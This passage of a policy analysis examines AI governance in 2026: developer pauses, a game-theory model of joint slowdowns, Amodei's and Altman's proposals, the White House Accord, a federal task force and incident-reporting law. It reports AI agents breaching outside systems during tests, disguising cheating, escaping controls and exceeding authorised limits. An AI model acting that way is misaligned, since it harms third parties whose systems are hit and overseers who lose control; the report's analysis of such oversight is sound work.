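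Anthropic gave several reasons. Kaplan argued that stopping alone would not help anyone if less careful competitors carried on. The company also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might not be able to meet the strictest security standards in the old policy. On this view, it was better to weaken the promise than to eventually have to break it.

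Critics replied that Anthropic had removed the promise just as it was becoming a burden. The condition about a lead adds to the problem, because Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant. It might seldom have such a lead, since Amodei wrote in November, in a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the risk reports but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never reach a point that set off an alarm.

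Anthropic's appeal to honesty is somewhat persuasive, since it changed the policy openly and published its reasons. But a company could make the same argument for changing any inconvenient promise. The old policy would have proved its value only if Anthropic had kept it while a rival pulled ahead, and Anthropic changed it before anyone could see whether it would do so.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

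A developer can also weaken a commitment by changing who carries it out, without editing the commitment itself. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. A spokesperson said "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). The Next Web, which published that article, conceded in an update that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report by then.

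The newspaper and OpenAI disagree more about the word "disbanded" than about the facts. Nobody seems to have lost a job, and the newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI said it had research leaders for those subjects and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

Constantin originally complained that no single team had a complete view any longer. Jain may have one, but the July attack shows why the arrangement matters. The attack combined hacking skill, large-scale cooperation among agents and an attempt to disguise cheating, so a specialist in only one of these might have underestimated it. OpenAI reorganised the work without amending the Preparedness Framework, so no rule on amendments would have given outsiders a say.

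### Pauses, delays and withheld models

Several restraints in the second half of 2026 went beyond what the written policies clearly required.

| Restraint | Who decided | How long | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (August) | OpenAI's management | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Management |
| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and pauses riskier training environments (August) | Anthropic's management | Several weeks, at least for the training environments | Management |
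| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models (September) | OpenAI's management | 11 days for training | Management |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | OpenAI's management | No end date announced | Management, though the Safety and Security Committee could still halt a release |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model (announced 30 November) | Anthropic; the board's part is unclear | At least six weeks, from November to January | Management, unless the board objected |
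| Anthropic keeps each new frontier model out of research on making its successors more capable (announced 30 November) | Anthropic; the board's part is unclear | 14 days per model, as an experiment | Management, unless the board objected |

OpenAI later explained that the August pause Heath reported had stopped reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, rather than all training. The September pause covered more, including evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the decision depended on its own judgment.

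The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The series continued, and by late November OpenAI had published a chart of its pretraining progress that included GPT-6.2 and a further internal model, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

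On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April. A month later it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments.

Anthropic's decisions of 30 November were different because Amodei denied that any incident had caused the delay to pretraining of its next model. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale internal research continued during the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the improvements were not good enough by January. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow.

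The 14-day wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Researchers can still use it for safety and security work once Anthropic considers it safe for internal use.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company decides both when its security is good enough and where safety research ends and capability research begins. The delay was not entirely news, since Anthropic had told investors in the October prospectus that it had put off a pretraining run for more than a month. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before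 the listing.

The prospectus makes Anthropic's claim of a delay more credible, as Tech Trenches concedes, because a company takes a legal risk if it invents a delay in a document for investors. METR's staff inside Anthropic may also be able to see when pretraining starts, though they cannot enforce a date. It is harder to judge how much Anthropic sacrificed. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the stock at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it. Anthropic moved more than 100 engineers, which is probably stronger evidence of a sacrifice than the rise in its shares is against one.

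Anthropic has not yet turned these restraints into binding policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls them first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. Until it does, ending the 14-day wait could be easier than amending the Responsible Scaling Policy, a change that needs the board's approval.

### A two-company game

A simple game helps explain why a company might refuse to pause alone and later do so. Two developers each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one pauses, it gets −1 and the other gets 4. After an incident, racing also lowers a company's payoff by $c$, which might include the risk of another accident, angry staff or a government order. The figures are invented. In the table, company A's payoff comes first.

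| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | −1, 4 − c |
| A races | 4 − c, −1 | 1 − c, 1 − c |

If B pauses, A gets 3 from pausing and $4-c$ from racing, so it prefers to pause only if $c$ is above 1. If B races, A gets −1 from pausing and $1-c$ from racing, so it prefers to pause only if $c$ is above 2.

Below 1, both companies race, though both would be better off if both paused. Above 2, both pause whatever they expect of each other. Between 1 and 2, each pauses only if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on trust. If A thinks B will pause with probability $p$, its expected payoffs are

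$$\text{Pause: } 3p-(1-p)=4p-1$$

$$\text{Race: } p(4-c)+(1-p)(1-c)=1+3p-c$$

and pausing is better when

$$p>2-c.$$

A has to be more than 80% sure that B will pause when $c=1.2$, but 20% is enough when $c=1.8$. A modest incident can therefore produce a joint pause only between companies that can check on each other, while checking is less important after a severe one.

The cost can differ between the two companies. If $c$ is 2.5 for the company whose model caused the incident and 0.5 for its rival, the first company pauses and gets −1, while the rival races and gets 3.5. OpenAI was in roughly this position in September, when it stopped training after its own failure and described the result as a competitive cost.

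The cost of racing, $c$, falls as public attention to an incident fades. If it drops from 2.4 to 1.4, a joint pause can survive as long as neither company starts to doubt the other. If it drops to 0.8, both race again. A law that punished racing would keep the cost up after public attention had moved on. With $c$ at 0.5, a fine of more than 1.5 would make both companies pause. Each would get 3 rather than 0.5, and neither would pay the fine, so a developer has a reason to ask for regulation of itself.

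Nobody can observe $c$, so the game can explain almost any decision after the fact. It is more useful for working out what a proposal to slow down would have to change.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei used to think slowing AI development was more or less impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, notes that Amodei still held this view in January 2026. He had changed his mind by September.

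Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had been helping to build its successors much faster since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could go wrong. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He does not derive this estimate from a measurement.

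He also thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023. Models then had little ability to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling models that have these abilities. Researchers can study these abilities in today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

In terms of the game, Amodei is trying to make racing look less attractive to companies that had no accident of their own, by asking every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. His proposal for embedded evaluators would help with trust, since a company is more likely to pause if someone independent can confirm that its rivals have paused too. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own, which Puel describes as the first such unilateral move by a developer, though a modest one.

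The next step in Amodei's plan, which is harder, is for companies in democratic countries to adopt common limits. He concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers usually lose from such deals. Developers may therefore be unable to agree to a joint pause that would leave them all better off.

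The day before Amodei's essay appeared, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had told staff he might try something similar, a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. At the time, OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A pause in training can free computers for paying users, whose revenue may offset part of the pause's cost.

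Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's essay. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan, and that Musk's reply, "Dario is right", mentioned no particular policy. Google kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases are little evidence of whether Google slowed training, but they gave Anthropic little reason to expect a joint pause.

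In his second essay, Amodei relies less on voluntary action and asks for legislation. He wants developers to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could stop any of these steps. The law would also require embedded evaluators and set safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities. After a large advance, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.

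Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, so its experiment cannot show what a wait of two or three months would do. The shorter wait is consistent with the game, in which a company will accept a larger sacrifice if its rivals have to make it too.

Amodei still thinks a complete halt would be infeasible and undesirable. He argues for a "race to the top", in which competition rewards careful companies. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that paused alone would lose less than the game assumes, because it would attract staff and customers.

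Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad bargain. Anthropic's progress encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices badly inadequate. Amodei's story about recruits is plausible evidence that companies copy each other's safety measures, but it does not show that they copy them fast enough to make up for the faster race.

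### Altman and Brockman's limits on intelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, hours after Amodei's. They argue that developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

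NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports a complaint that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. The proposed remedy for this trust problem is a shared measure called perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the week before.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in fragments called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the $i$-th token that actually came up a probability of $p_i$, its perplexity over $N$ tokens is

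$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better.

Perplexity is hard to compare across developers because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage a total log-probability of −200, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. The first has a perplexity of $e^{2}\approx 7.4$ and the second $e^{2.5}\approx 12.2$, though they predicted the passage equally well. Regulators could correct for this by measuring per character, but differences in test material would remain.

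Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the progress came from training after the first stage. A company could respect a limit on perplexity and still keep advancing quickly through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's willingness to publish its scores still has some value because the scores give competitors a clearer view of its position. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that outsiders cannot verify the scores because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

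Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman's essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Those details would determine who has control. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea". According to Diario TI, the main difference from Amodei's plan is that OpenAI wants developers to agree on the limits, while Anthropic wants the law to set them. Without a penalty, an agreement among developers would hold only while each expected the others to keep it.

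### Do these calls protect incumbents?

When a leading company asks for strict rules, critics suspect that it wants to keep competitors out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this reaction to Amodei's proposals in June, and predicted that critics would also call frightening scenarios good marketing. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued in November that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shape the rules and shut out competitors.

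The game gives this objection some support. Two companies that both pause get 3 each, but the model doesn't include the source of that payoff. It could come from fewer accidents, or from charging customers more without having to spend money to keep up with each other. A joint slowdown could therefore be good for safety and still work like a cartel.

The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt. Amodei's principles apply to developers at or near the frontier, and SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that builds an app on another company's model would not have to hire auditors. Waiting periods would also mainly affect the leading developers and could give smaller companies time to catch up.

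That reply is weaker for a start-up that wants to become a frontier developer. The full set of rules would start to apply to it just as it began to compete with the leaders, who would already have the staff and evaluators to comply. A smaller company that depends on a leader's model would also have to wait if regulators delayed that model's release.

Some of Amodei's other positions are hard to explain as protection for Anthropic. He opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, even when they have complied with the law, and he wants states to remain free to regulate more strictly than Congress in most areas. An incumbent seeking protection would normally ask for immunity and a single national rule. Varied state laws could still favour Anthropic, because it can afford more lawyers than a start-up can, but greater liability would mostly hurt companies with large sales and a lot of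 money.

Le Pogam's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would be able to turn it off. Amodei does want them to follow clear procedures, according to Mynavi News, but officials were slow to explain the order against Fable 5, so Le Pogam has good reason to worry.

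## From a voluntary accord to enforceable rules

In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, six companies made promises about safety controls and audits that no court or agency can enforce directly. The accord is much weaker than the federal law that Dario Amodei, who signed it, asked for two months later. Europe and some American states have binding rules for frontier developers, but legislators wrote most of them before the attack on Hugging Face. A federal task force has until February 2027 to recommend what the government should do next.

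### The Accord's four layers

President Trump signed the one-page Accord alongside Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026), nearly two dozen executives attended the White House lunch that produced the Accord, so most of them did not sign it.

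The signatories agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes almost in full.

| Layer | Who appoints | Who receives the findings | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models in training and in use | Management | The internal team and, through it, the board committee | The internal team should see that someone fixes the problem |
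| Internal team that checks the controls | The company | The board committee | The committee should see that someone fixes the problem |
| External auditor or evaluator | The company, without government approval | The board committee; the company has no duty to publish or to tell the government | The same; the auditor cannot insist on a repair |
| Independent committee of the board | The company | Nobody outside the company | Nothing specified |

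The promise on internal controls is the broadest. It covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to a prototype like the one behind most of the July attack, which OpenAI never intended to release. The companies also promised to ensure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In *US AI accord*, Kumari links the demand for such oversight to the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic. But the accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop training.

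The internal team has to check that the controls work, but the company chooses the team's members and can presumably dismiss them. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, members of such a team might hesitate to report bad news, and the Accord offers them no protection beyond a promise to "empower" them.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* calls the external auditor the Accord's most interesting part and its main weakness. The Accord has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, how to test a model or whether to publish the results. Sarbanes-Oxley took the choice of auditor away from managers, but under the Accord the board committee only has to receive the auditor's reports. Management could still pick the auditor and negotiate the fee, which could expose the auditor to the kind of pressure that Arthur Andersen faced at Enron.

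The board committee's power would vary by company. OpenAI and Anthropic already have committees that could take on the role, but at Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any director who serves on one. Even a committee willing to act has no instructions on what to do when an auditor finds a serious problem. It could order a halt if the board had given it that authority, or it could ask management for another report.

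### The dates set in December

On 3 December the six companies met members of the administration's task force and agreed dates for parts of the Accord. CNA lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for introducing internal controls. These controls should monitor models' alignment and keep them from reaching outside systems in unexpected ways.

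- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls. Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review its compliance.

Oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs a standard for the auditor to apply. If the auditor helps write the standard, it will be judging its own work. If the board committee meets on the last permitted day, the standards may be only hours old, so the committee's first review could confirm that the arrangements exist but not that they work.

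None of the published dates carries a penalty for missing it, but they are still an improvement on the September text because a journalist or customer can ask a company in January who its auditor is. Anthropic and OpenAI should be able to answer easily, since they already have agreements with METR and other evaluators. The Accord probably requires more change from signatories that had no such agreements.

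### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. "Super intelligence" has been the administration's official term for AI since an executive order of 29 September. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Clayton, who chairs it, is the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He expects AI rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk, according to Hindustan Times. He and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord.

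The three vice-chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Michael has the most concrete task. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that he will build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards. This is awkward for Anthropic, which would be reporting its security failures to a system designed by an official of the Pentagon, which the company is fighting in court.

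Kupor has said the most about audits. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that auditors could report to corporate boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action. He said the government would not rely on companies' own assurances. The Accord gives officials no right to verify compliance, so this arrangement would go well beyond what the companies signed.

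The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, but sources differ on when that period began. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, counts from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, which makes the deadline 12 February 2027. MeriTalk (2026) links the 120 days to the announcement on 4 October, which would make the deadline 1 February. Both dates fall just after the companies' last milestone, so the Force should know by then which companies have met that milestone.

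At its first meeting, the Force asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan.

By then, the Force had already responded to an incident. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the response the Force's first "action". The Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. Clayton said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems and to prevent a recurrence. "If your product does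 that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks into websites.

The Force has no statutory authority and cannot fine anyone. Companies have reason to heed its warning because its members have other powers. Ferguson's agency can sue, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier, and the Commerce Department had already shown in June that it could take a model off the market within hours. A company that ignores the Force therefore risks action by another part of the government, but cannot know in advance what that action would be or which offence would prompt it.

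### Compulsory incident reports

Hindustan Times reports that the charter proposes examining whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get round safeguards. This is probably the Force's most important question, because control after a shock depends heavily on who finds out about it.

A president can do some of this without Congress. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers to report on their largest training runs and their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He could issue one of his own, but the next president could revoke it just as quickly.

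A duty to report also needs a definition of what to report, and the existing definitions are narrow. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model if either causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, but it could still qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, provided the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI and California could dispute whether the attack meets that test. The 20 visa applications almost certainly would not qualify.

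A definition of a reportable incident can also be too broad. If developers had to report every attempt to bypass their safeguards, a popular chatbot would generate far more reports than any agency could read. A rule limited to successful attempts, or to cases where a model reaches a real outside system without permission, would cover the incidents of 2026 and keep the number of reports manageable.

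The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that outsiders have not noticed. Reporting it would cost $C$, perhaps because a launch has to wait. If it says nothing, there is a probability $q$ that the authorities find out and impose a fine $F$. A company that cares only about money reports when

$$qF > C, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{C}{F}.$$

If reporting an incident would delay a launch and cost a company $100 million, California's maximum fine of $1 million would be too small to make reporting worthwhile, even if discovery were certain. A fine of $1.5 billion would be large enough whenever the chance of discovery was above about 7%. The $100 million and $1.5 billion figures are invented. Although real companies also worry about lawsuits and angry staff, a small fine works mainly on companies that would have reported anyway.

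Heavy penalties can backfire if they punish an incident itself rather than the failure to report it. In American aviation, pilots and others have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA since the 1970s, and the aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days. The Force's warning about late notification fits that approach, but its insistence that companies will answer for whatever their agents do fits less well, because a developer that expects to be punished for an incident has a reason to look less hard for one.

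A company also cannot report what it has not noticed, as OpenAI's slow discovery of the July attack showed. A duty to monitor would have to come before a duty to report, and the Accord's layer on internal controls would provide one if it were binding.

### What existing law allows

Three laws already require frontier developers to report incidents, or will soon.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
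|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Serious incidents involving the most capable models, "without undue delay" | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| Audit | The European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | No compulsory outside audit; developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | No compulsory outside audit |
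| Power to halt | The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing | None | None |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | Developers' duties August 2025; the Commission's enforcement powers August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

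The European law is by far the strongest. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. A voluntary code of practice fills in some details, such as a five-day deadline for the first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the law still applies to it.

The Commission's power to halt has geographical limits. A developer could obey an order to withdraw a model by switching it off only in Europe, and the order would not normally stop the company from training a successor in California. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, and nobody has tested whether it would use them against an American company over the American government's objections.

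In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have given the state power to halt releases by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, but the changes she negotiated before and after signing removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

Illinois has gone further on audits, and the law firm Crowell & Moring singles it out for requiring safety audits under SB 315. The firm also says that California has created a process for validating AI auditors, through laws signed at about the time of the Accord. The relevant bills are SB 813 and AB 1405. An early draft of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models, and given developers of certified models some protection in court. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol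 with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

These laws could supply part of what the Accord lacks. If California keeps a list of acceptable auditors, a company that hires somebody else will have to explain why. However, a list does not force a company to let the auditor see anything, and if a certificate that protects a company in court is easy to get, that protection can weaken an important incentive.

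### Laws from before and after the summer

The European Union adopted its Act in 2024, and California and New York passed their laws in 2025, so none of the three was a response to the incidents of 2026. The timing can suggest otherwise because the Commission's powers took effect within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, and New York's law takes effect a few months after it. Crowell & Moring suggest that the recent breaches helped to prompt the wave of state laws, which may be true of some. It is less likely for Illinois, whose legislature normally finishes its regular session at the end of May. Legislators had probably voted on SB 315 before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though the governor may have signed it later.

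Legislators introduced both of California's auditor bills in early 2025, before the attack, and the bills became law after it. The attack may have helped them pass but cannot have inspired them, which fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

The new federal measures since July are the Accord, which is voluntary, and the Force, which can only make recommendations. No legislature has responded to the summer's incidents by creating a power to stop a frontier model, and most earlier laws don't include one either.

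### Bills in Congress

Congress has several drafts to choose from. Crowell & Moring reported in October that Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the Accord's ideas: internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent evaluation. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI had a framework ready the same week. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that OpenAI wanted "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones.

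An older bill would give the government a veto. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed in September 2025 that developers submit their most advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Releasing a system without submitting it would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

The fight over state laws makes it harder to establish enforceable rules. In 2025 the House voted for a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft legislation overriding many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

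A federal law could make the rules tighter or looser, depending on whether it sets a minimum or a maximum. If Congress copied California's law, SB 53, and let states go further, developers in the other 49 states would gain duties and Illinois would keep its audits. If Congress copied SB 53 but barred stricter state rules, Illinois would lose its audits. SB 53 allows California to let developers meet its reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal rule, which would save them from filing the same incident twice.

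Legislators may also have trouble writing rules for a review system they cannot see. In September a coalition organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, which resulted from the June executive order. The coalition argued that Congress needed the framework to write sound law (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

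The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its unfinished bills expire then. The Force's report is due about a month later, so any law based on its findings will need a new bill, and some of these bills will probably need new sponsors.

### Investigations

An investigation can produce binding rules without any new law. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

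The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might make parts of the Accord enforceable. Privacy Shield, an arrangement between the United States and the European Union that ran from 2016 to 2020, is a precedent. American companies joined voluntarily and promised to follow certain privacy rules, and the FTC brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to be complying. If one of the six signatories falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the FTC could bring a case on the same grounds.

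Such cases often end in a settlement that binds the company for 20 years, with heavy fines for breaking it. Facebook settled with the FTC in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement. A developer could avoid this risk by saying as little as possible about its compliance, since the Accord imposes no duty to publish. Ferguson, as head of the FTC, would also have to decide whether to sue a company over an accord that he is helping to promote as a vice-chair of the Force.

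Senator Hawley opened an inquiry in September into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Senators can demand documents and embarrass executives in public, but they cannot fine a company for poor containment. If the inquiry finds evidence that OpenAI missed early warnings, it would help Hawley argue for his existing bill, which would let the government block a release.

According to Eastland, agents from OpenAI targeted an Australian government website. A foreign government has a right to protect its systems, but prosecuting the developer would be hard. Computer crime laws in Australia and the United States depend largely on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the agents to leave their test. Clayton's principle that developers are responsible for what their products do is easier to apply in a civil case, or as a condition of doing business with a government.

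State officials have moved fastest. California's attorney general sued OpenAI less than four months after the company admitted its role in the attack. Private plaintiffs have also sued, but Crowell & Moring note that several have filed antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. The firm adds that the Accord's promise of regular meetings to agree on standards may raise the same concern. The companies could therefore be sued both for carelessness and for agreeing with competitors on precautions.

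### Self-regulation as official policy

Critics say the Accord turns self-regulation into government policy, and the president himself called it "self-policing". Trahan complained that the Force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and her fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or just publicity.

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about what people may post. In July, *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) proposed three requirements for real oversight. The overseers need to make binding decisions and have funding that the company cannot take back. They should apply standards that the company cannot change whenever it likes. The public should be able to read their decisions and the company's response.

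The Accord meets none of these requirements as written. Each company hires and pays its own auditor, the companies agree the standards among themselves, and nobody has to publish anything. Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in recommending bodies like their own, and reviewing a deleted post is much easier than judging a dangerous model. But their test does not depend on the subject, and most of it would be familiar to people who work in banks or airlines.

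The record of earlier promises is not encouraging either. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in 2023. When Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 of those companies on their public conduct two years later, the average was a little over half of the available marks, and 11 of the 16 scored zero for securing their models' weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but their promises have limited value to outsiders who cannot check them.

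This history also weakens the critics' case in one respect, because the Accord did not introduce self-regulation. That was already the federal approach before September, under presidents of both parties. The administration's attitude to outside scrutiny did change. David Sacks, its former AI adviser, had dismissed external assessments as "pseudoscience", and officials distrusted evaluators with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation and includes many people worried about AI. Eastland reports that the Accord's support for third-party evaluators was therefore a real shift. The Accord came five weeks before the midterm elections, when more than seven in ten voters said in a Quinnipiac University poll that they preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. The companies and the White House agreed the new dates a month after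 the vote, which is modest evidence that the effort was not only about winning the elections.

The administration defends cooperation as quicker and more adaptable than regulation. Vice President JD Vance praised this approach on the day of the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Kupor adds that slowing American companies down would not stop foreign adversaries. The argument about adaptability has some merit. The tests that mattered for a chatbot in 2023 would have missed most of what went wrong in 2026, and a statute that listed them would already need replacing.

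Speed is a weaker argument for the voluntary accord than it seems. The companies signed it ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the July attack, and their minimum standards are due more than six months after the attack. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley 30 days after WorldCom announced its accounting misstatements. Congress had a draft bill ready then, as it does now.

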